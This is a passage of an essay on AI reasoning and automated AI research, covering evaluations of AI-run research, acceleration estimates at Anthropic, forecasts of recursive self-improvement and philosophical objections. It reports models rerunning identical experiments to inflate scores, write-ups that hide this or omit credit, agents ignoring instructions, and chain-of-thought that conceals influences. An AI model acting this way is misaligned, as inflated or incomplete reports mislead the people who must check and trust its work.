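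The effect can also take a long time to appear. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change too. A firm that drafts contracts twice as fast gains little if its lawyers still take a week to approve them.

New abilities may leave almost no trace in national economic figures. GDP mostly counts what people pay for, and anyone can read the disproof of the unit distance conjecture for free. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program and someone repairs it before an attack, the benefit is an avoided loss, which no statistician records. So weak national figures are good evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed most paid work, but we can learn very little from them about whether the models can do things that no earlier tool could.

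Strong productivity figures wouldn't settle that question either. American output per hour grew by close to 3% a year on average between 1947 and 1973, even though very few firms owned a computer for much of that period. That was faster than in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If language models only wrote routine letters and translated old code ten times as fast as people, national productivity could still eventually grow very quickly. An economist would have to examine particular tasks to find out whether anyone could have done them before.

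## AI research done by AI

The companies that build frontier models especially want those models to do AI research. If models could do it, each generation could help build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. Research is also a harder test of reasoning than most paid work, because much of the job is deciding what to do.

### Why research is a hard test

Research often starts without a client's brief, which a freelance project has, or an exact statement, which the unit distance problem had. Someone has to pick a question that is open, answerable and worth the money, then decide which of many ideas justify an expensive experiment.

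The experiment may not give a clear answer either. Suppose a change to a model's training raises its test score by one point. The change may have helped, the run may have had lucky random starting numbers, or the new version may simply have trained for longer. The researcher can't look up which explanation is right, so they have to judge whether to run more tests or try something else. AI researchers call skill at these choices "research taste", which is close to what Gowers calls a nose.

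Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers, who thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most of them also predicted that automating the engineering alone would speed up AI research significantly. Both predictions seem correct so far.

### What changes when machines produce ideas

Economists treat the production of ideas separately from other work because using an idea doesn't use it up. A machine that bakes bread twice as fast gives one bakery a one-time doubling of output, while every bakery can use a better recipe at the same time and keep using it. Some ideas also speed up research, so automating research can raise the rate of growth as well as the level of output.

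A simple equation for this is:

growth rate of A = k × √(L × C) ÷ A^b

Here A is the stock of ideas, measured by how much known methods multiply the effect of a given amount of computing. L is research labour, C is the computing available for experiments, and k is a constant. The square root gives labour and experiments equal weight, as Cotra (2026) assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Dividing by A^b allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a larger b means they get harder faster.

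Suppose A grows by 50% a year and b is 1/4. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and computing power stays the same, growth doubles to 100% a year, because it rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. This boost fades as A grows. Once A is 16 times as large, A^b has doubled, which brings growth back down to 50%.

Suppose instead that the researchers are AI systems running on the methods they discover, so that L rises in proportion to A. When A is 16 times as large, L is too, and growth is 50% × 4 ÷ 2 = 100% and still rising. If b were 3/4, the divisor would be 8 and growth would have fallen to 25%. In this model, then, automated research speeds up if b is below 1/2 and its growth falls toward zero if b is above 1/2, but nobody knows b precisely.

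This feedback is why forecasters care so much about whether AI can do research, and why it matters which parts it can do. If models can do only the engineering, people's judgement still limits L.

### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique, a way to improve a model after pretraining. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, which is about four months on a single AI processor and cost thousands of dollars. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

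The researchers compared each model's invention with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the SDPO paper. The researchers measured how much of SDPO's improvement over a strong older method each invention achieved. For example, if the older method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an invention that scored 51.5 would get 15%.

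GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% when scores were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous reading gives it 35%, but its method made training much slower. Even the smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same name, puts Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

The models' write-ups made these results look better than they were. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good ones. If scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten typically beats the average by about 1.5 points, even if the method does nothing. Both models noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.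 Both write-ups also gave little credit to the existing work behind the methods.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out before Epoch AI finished its report. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the technique in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper.

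The 15% is harder to interpret if a model can't match SDPO even when given the instructions. In that case, some of its shortfall comes from carrying out the research rather than from a lack of ideas, but the test can't measure how much.

Epoch AI's test also sets a high bar, because it compared the models with a published method, SDPO, that worked, and most ideas researchers try don't. It didn't compare them with people who had the same budget, and many competent teams would also have used 3,000 GPU-hours without finding anything as good. The models' inflated write-ups are harder to excuse, because a person who has to check every claim in an AI's report saves much less time than the report suggests.

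### Two unpublished questions

Epoch AI's test gave the models a score to raise, but plenty of research has no such score. To grade work on open-ended questions, Kirgis and colleagues used what they call shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). An agent takes on the central question of a good paper that hasn't been published yet, and the people who wrote that paper grade the result. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method over sending AI-written papers to a conference because they consider peer review overstretched and partly a matter of luck.

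The researchers tested AI agents using two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, which would have been remarkable two years earlier, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the blog AI as Normal Technology, attributes the rejections partly to the agents dropping their ambitious targets within a day and ignoring instructions.

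Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and after spending months on their own answers, they may have been hard on different ones. But few people could better judge whether an agent had missed the point. NeurIPS also rejects most papers written by people, so rejection alone would be weak evidence of poor research. Giving up on the hard version of a question after a day, with five days left, is stronger evidence, because the agents apparently had time to do better and misjudged how to use it.

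### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A month after Epoch AI's report, METR published evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

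Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports estimates based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3.

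METR also guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The index is public, but according to Cotra, the reasons for thinking AI is behind most of the acceleration are not. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers weren't sure how to combine it.

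Anthropic's public statements may have understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In a public document in August, it said that AI was doing so, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

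### How much research the models must be doing

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains that doubling progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing for training. If each supplies half and only the methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double total progress. In the idea equation, growth rises with the square root of labour, so tripling growth takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and raises it to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

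That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on weighting labour and experiments equally.

If a tenfold speed-up is real, though, it is hard to attribute to engineering alone. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of the week choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI did everything else instantly, the researcher would still be only five times as fast. So either these judgements take up less than a tenth of researchers' time, or the models help with them too, or the tenfold figure is too high, and the published evidence doesn't show which.

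Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people would have sped Anthropic up as much, since ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. But the company could presumably have developed the same models some years later with the staff it had. By that standard, METR found a very large productivity gain, but it did not find that the models had ideas their users wouldn't have had.

This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with the two experiments. A model can make researchers much faster even if it is bad at running a project without them. METR also studied Anthropic's internal use of AI up to October, including models newer than those in Epoch AI's main test.

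### Whether the gap is growing

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) offers a more general explanation. The researchers, who expect AI to keep improving quickly, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked results and what it can do on open-ended ones. Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use the first kind of task, so they think the tests make self-improvement look closer than it is. Their main evidence is the rejected papers, which come from their own research programme.

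There is good reason to expect such a gap, since reinforcement learning depends on results that are easy to check, and judging a research paper takes an expert. The gap also fits the models' success on open problems in mathematics, where Lean can check the answer, and their failure to meet an employee's standard in Hong's tests.

Showing that the gap is *growing* would require repeating the same open-ended test on successive models, and there are only two shadow evaluations so far. Some evidence suggests that it isn't growing. Scores have also risen quickly on the Remote Labor Index, where people rather than programs judge freelance projects, and Owen and Bye think that recent models did far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. But freelance projects come with a brief, so they are weak evidence of how well models choose the question.

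### Two forecasts for the next experiment

The day Kapoor and colleagues published their argument, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

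This was a sudden change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November.

They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives the middle or second half of 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff report gives the middle of 2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027, which is earlier because the model includes the feedback from AI to further research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns, which hints at a low b in the equation.

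These methods are less independent than they look. Several start from METR's figure of 1.7 or from what Anthropic's staff say about themselves, so those will all be wrong if AI's share of the acceleration is much smaller. The forecasters acknowledge that a model that had given an outcome less than a 4% chance might need rebuilding, so it is odd to rely on it for a date three months away.

The forecast makes a fairly testable claim about judgement. In the filtered runs, AI's research taste in September 2026 typically matches that of a median human researcher. If so, agents in the next shadow evaluation should choose sensible experiments and stick with a hard question for longer than a day. Some of their papers should satisfy the original authors during 2027, and most should by the end of that year. On a new version of Epoch AI's test, models should soon get well past 15%, and a superhuman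 researcher should usually match or beat the human method.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the agents will do the engineering faster and better, but the original authors will still reject the papers. Their view is harder to apply to Epoch AI's test, where inventing the method is open-ended but a program can score the result. A model could make real progress on that test by trying many variations, without getting better at choosing questions.

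Another benchmark record would fit both views. A run of accepted papers in the first half of 2027 would be strong evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' view, and another run of rejections late that year would be strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's. Both Epoch AI and Kapoor's group plan to repeat their tests with newer models. They will need new questions each time, because SDPO was in the newer models' training data before Epoch AI finished writing up its results.

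## Whether producing good arguments amounts to reasoning

Some critics would deny that a model reasons even if it proved every theorem and diagnosed every patient correctly. Their objections concern how the model gets its answers, or what reasoning is, so no test score or proof the model produces can refute them.

### Doing only what people order

Ada Lovelace made the oldest of these objections about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The same seems to hold for a language model. People supplied the code, training text, prompt and random numbers that determine its output, so any new idea in the output must be theirs.

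Turing (1950) thought that Lovelace had described the evidence available to her, which didn't prove anything about all possible machines. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that did originate things. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. He also said that machines often surprised him. He suggested that people who think machines can't surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

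The appeal to surprise is the weakest part of this reply, because output can be unpredictable without being original. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer whose answers nobody would call original. It answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers from earlier ones.

His discussion of learning machines gives a better answer. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments, and expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. That is a good description of how companies now train models. It also undermines the phrase "know how to order", because nobody at OpenAI knew how to order a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, although they could ask for one.

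We give credit to whoever found the proofs of Euclid's theorems, even though the theorems were implicit in his axioms. Someone who agrees with Lovelace could say the disproof was implicit in what people had given the model, but that alone wouldn't be a reason to deny the model credit.

### Stochastic parrots and Markov processes

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they use probabilities to imitate language without understanding it. Højer (2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*.

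In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the current state. For a language model, the state is the text it can currently take into account, up to some maximum number of tokens. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token from that text alone, so it is a Markov process. Shannon's game with the books was a simpler Markov process, with a state one word long. Højer argues that when a model's output looks logical, it only reflects regularities the model picked up from its training data.

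Højer suggests two ways to measure how close those regularities come to logic. One is to reword a question without changing its logic and see how far the model's probabilities move. If "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the distance is 0.2. A perfectly consistent system would score 0. The other is to give the model premises such as "it rained" and "if it rained, the street is wet", and see how far the probability of the right conclusion falls short of 1. Højer points out that training a model to match text doesn't force either number to zero. He would rather call what models do "inference", in the statistician's sense.

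The Markov description is accurate but far too broad. A computer's next state depends only on its memory and input, so any program with finite memory fits the description, usually with every probability equal to 0 or 1. Even Lean, a proof assistant that applies the rules of logic very strictly, fits it. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) mentions the "redescription fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a model lacks an ability because all it does is linear algebra or next-token prediction.

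Højer's point about guarantees is stronger, and it doesn't depend on Markov processes. Unless it has a bug, Lean can't accept an invalid step, while a language model can write one at any time. But people can also write invalid steps, and Højer's own measures treat consistency as a matter of degree, which researchers can test. Changing the names in planning problems is a rough version of his first test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems after the change. He also describes a model as optimised to produce the most likely next token given a body of text, but this leaves out much of what shapes a reasoning model, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not anybody has written them before.

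Williamson attacks the parrot comparison differently, arguing that very good prediction requires some sort of understanding. He contrasts his page of geometry with the opening of a 1909 book on algebra, which introduces a monkey called Genius. Nobody can do much more than guess the next word about the monkey, and people have this kind of prediction in mind when they compare AI systems to parrots. Predicting the next symbol in a proof can require far more than guessing.

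Arithmetic gives a simpler example. In a correct text, the digits after "48,317 × 9,206 =" are 444,806,302. A system can't reliably predict such digits for new pairs of numbers unless it does something equivalent to multiplying. So we learn very little about how much work a prediction takes from the fact that a system "only predicts the next token". But a pocket calculator also multiplies, and few people think it understands numbers. Williamson's argument therefore answers the parrot objection by showing that a good enough predictor has to do the work that the text depends on. It leaves open whether doing that work is the same as understanding.

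### A table of every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. People wrote all the replies in advance, and the machine just looks them up. It would pass any test of conversation within that length, but hardly anyone would say it thinks. Block concluded that good answers aren't enough for intelligence, because how a machine produces them also matters.

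A language model can't be a table like this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but even ten sensible choices for each token would leave 10^100 prompts, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A model with a trillion parameters has only 10^12 numbers to store everything it has learned. It has to use the same numbers to answer many different prompts, so it must generalise in some way.

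Generalising isn't necessarily reasoning, though. A calculator that multiplies ten-digit numbers can handle about 10^20 problems without storing the answers. A program that replies "Tell me more" to everything can handle all 10^470 prompts. A model could also have memorised the answers to common questions while generalising badly on the rest, and the altered riddles suggest that some models partly do this.

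Even a model that only copied passages would have to choose which text to reproduce, and *Language and Thought* (2025) points out that this choice "is itself an extraordinarily difficult inference problem". In Block's machine, the people who wrote the table had already made that choice.

Block's general point still holds, because two systems could behave identically and still work in very different ways. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it works. When they replaced Texas with California inside Claude, its answer changed to Sacramento, which is evidence that at least some answers depend on intermediate facts.

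### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment is more radical, because it would apply to any program, however it worked. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes and passes back the ones the rules prescribe. His answers are so good that the people outside think he is fluent, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

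The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say the man would then be running a second system, whose understanding he doesn't share. By this stage, both sides are mostly restating their original views.

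The thought experiment also relies on our intuition about a man with a book, which may be a poor guide to something as large as a language model. Even a small model that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time needs about 7.2 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. At one operation a second, this would take the man about 228 years of nonstop work. Searle could fairly reply that being slow or complicated doesn't create understanding, so the difference in scale weakens the intuition but doesn't refute the argument.

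Whether or not Searle was right, his argument applies equally to a language model, MYCIN and a chess program, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It also sets no limit on how good the answers can be. If the man in the room passed out a valid proof of an open conjecture, mathematicians would have their proof, even though he wouldn't know he had produced one.

### Explanations without inference

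Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make a narrower argument about abduction, or reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn may conclude that it rained, although a neighbour could have used a sprinkler. Floridi's group argues that models only appear to reason this way. The models produce probable text, which looks like abduction because they learned from people's explanations.

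For example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil, and says the battery is more likely. A mechanic might say the same. But according to Floridi and colleagues, the model gives this answer because explanations of car trouble usually take this form, including the choice of a most likely cause. They add that a model proposes explanations without testing them against reality, and tends to offer one even when the right answer is "I don't know".

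This is a sensible warning to anyone who relies on a model's explanations, but it is less convincing as an account of what models can't do. Floridi and colleagues suggest that when models outperform people, the models may have seen many similar examples, yet they treat failure on a slightly changed problem as a sign that the models never understood the original. If success shows memorisation and failure shows a lack of reasoning, it's hard to see what result could count against the theory.

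Floridi's group also writes that a language model "proves nothing" and doesn't follow the rules of logic. Within a year, models had written proofs of famous conjectures, and Lean had accepted every step. The group could answer that Lean did the checking, since they think a model's need for outside tools only confirms what it lacks. But a doctor choosing between two diagnoses may also need an outside tool, such as a blood test, and working out which test would decide between them is part of the doctor's reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview did something similar when it guessed what might be wrong with a program and ran the program to find out.

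Floridi and colleagues' point about experience is harder to answer. People learn that fire causes smoke partly by seeing it happen, while a text-only model learns it from sentences. They accept that sentences are often enough for answering questions about causes, but knowledge learned this way may fail in situations nobody has described. That would limit how well models reason about the physical world. It matters much less in mathematics, where people rely less on this kind of experience.

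### Taking premises to support a conclusion

Some philosophers set a more precise standard for reasoning. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. Knowing that rain makes the streets wet, this person concludes that the streets are wet and chooses shoes accordingly. Boghossian asks what makes this an inference rather than one thought simply causing another.

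Under Boghossian's taking condition, people infer something only if they take their premises to support their conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) describes a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought reliably causes the second, and its content matters. But the man isn't inferring anything, because he doesn't regard his fun as evidence of suffering.

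A language model can write that its premises support its conclusion, and withdraw the conclusion when it finds they don't. To meet the condition for reasoning, though, it must also have reached the conclusion because of that support. The written steps are unreliable evidence of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, usually didn't mention the hints that had changed its answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), William Merrill says that a chain of thought doesn't have to mean anything at all. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to report their reasoning accurately.

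On other problems, such as tracking five cups through a long series of swaps, a model's answer clearly does depend on the written steps. So a model may base its conclusion on its stated premises in some cases and not in others. Even when it does, Boghossian could say that the model only moved from one line to the next and never *took* the premises to support the conclusion.

Boghossian excludes machines for a different reason. He uses "inference" to mean something we can hold the thinker responsible for doing well or badly, and we hold a machine's designers or users responsible instead. This is mostly a choice of what to study. He says he is stipulating the kind of inference he cares about, and he accepts that a looser notion may fit what we call inference in animals and machines. His view is therefore compatible with most of what AI researchers claim.

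It is also doubtful that people always meet the condition. Hardly anyone who sees rain and concludes that the ground is wet thinks "these premises support that conclusion". Boghossian replies that in quick inferences people tacitly take the premises to support the conclusion. That may be right, but if tacit taking counts, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a person does it and a model doesn't. The condition also risks an infinite regress. If seeing that the premises support the conclusion requires an inference, that inference needs its own taking, and so on. Boghossian thinks that we see the most basic connections by intuition, which would stop the regress.

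Wright (2012), however, says that the taking condition should be dropped, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain through inference. If people often infer without meeting the condition, a model's failure to meet it isn't a reason to say that the model can't infer.

Gottlieb and colleagues try to separate inference from association by asking what can change each. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. The smell will make them feel sick even after they learn that somebody had poisoned that serving. Reasons don't break an association, but it fades if the person repeatedly smells lutefisk without getting sick or comes to connect it with something pleasant. An inference, by contrast, should respond to a reason.

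They then consider how people change a model's behaviour. Training on more text resembles the fading of an association, and training with rewards resembles attaching a good or bad feeling to it. Although telling the model something in a conversation looks more like giving it a reason, they argue that it isn't, because a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its weights (the numbers adjusted during training), which don't change during a conversation. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association.

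The step about weights is hard to accept. Someone with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change their mind during a conversation, even if they remember none of it the next day. If a user tells a model that a bridge on its route is closed, it can choose another route. The lutefisk eater, by contrast, can't stop feeling sick after being told about the poison. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that one kind of learning within a prompt doesn't look much like association. For example, given that 1 goes to 3, 2 goes to 5 and 3 goes to 7, a model can work out that 4 goes to 9.

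They make the better point that a model's errors alone can't show that it doesn't reason, because a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a step in a pupil's proof as wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

### People and models on everyday problems

Critics often say that models only match patterns, while people reason from an abstract understanding of how the world works. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether people do reason this way. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. Each person answered 55 of the 433 questions.

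In one question, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the task is to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another, a painting is north of Ali, and the task is to say where it is after Ali turns around (still north). Someone applying a general rule should do equally well whether the object is a painting or a city.

People got 71% of the answers right, and small changes to the questions made a big difference. They did better on questions about north and south when the other object was a distant city than when it was something nearby. When asked about coffee on the table, 79% correctly said that it would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% did when the question had stew instead of coffee.

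Many of the models found the same questions hard. The one that most resembled people, a version of Google's Gemma with 12 billion parameters, scored 61%. Across question types, its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the human errors, because people in a second group of 70 tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and wrote justifications for them.

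Studdiford and Lupyan then examined Gemma's attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. They ran the model on one question but replaced a single head's output with what it had produced on a slightly different question. Some heads affected the answer more when the questions differed in an irrelevant detail, such as a painting instead of a mountain, and others when the difference mattered, such as north instead of south. So the model represented abstract relations as well as particular objects.

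When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the heads that responded to irrelevant details, the model's answers became much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to abstract relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. They conclude that the model resembles people because it matches patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

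The evidence about people is indirect, because nobody switched off parts of their brains, and Block's machine shows that similar answers can come from different processes. The stew question is also not a very fair test. People who hear that there is stew on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may assume that she is about to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. That is a reasonable way to read a story, even if it gives the wrong answer to a logic puzzle.

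The strongest models didn't fit the pattern as well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and their answers were less like people's because they avoided many common mistakes. The researchers couldn't examine how these models work inside, so the results from Gemma may not apply to them. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that the better models still match patterns but have learned more suitable abstractions.

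Still, the study makes it hard to use "pattern matching" as a reason to deny that models reason. Studdiford and Lupyan also describe earlier work in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still said it was "less even" than 400. If depending on irrelevant details means someone isn't reasoning, people often don't reason either. It seems more sensible to say that reasoning can involve a lot of pattern matching, and that people and models both reason unevenly.

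### The word and the work

Whether a model's process counts as reasoning depends largely on the definition. If inference requires responsibility, as Boghossian holds, then models don't infer. Kempt and Lavie start from the traditional view that reasoning leads from one stage of understanding to another by manipulating symbols, but argue that models have shown many reasoning tasks don't require this. On their broader definition, models do reason. Another benchmark result won't settle the disagreement, because both sides could accept it.

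The choice of definition does have some practical importance, because if a model can't be responsible for its conclusions, somebody else has to be.

Whether language models do work that earlier tools could not is separate from whether they reason, and answering it requires comparing them with those tools. *Language and Thought* describes language models as the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many subjects. Someone could reject the word "reasoning" there and still agree that no earlier program could handle such a range. Conversely, most people would say that MYCIN reasoned, although it could not use a doctor's notes unless someone translated them first.
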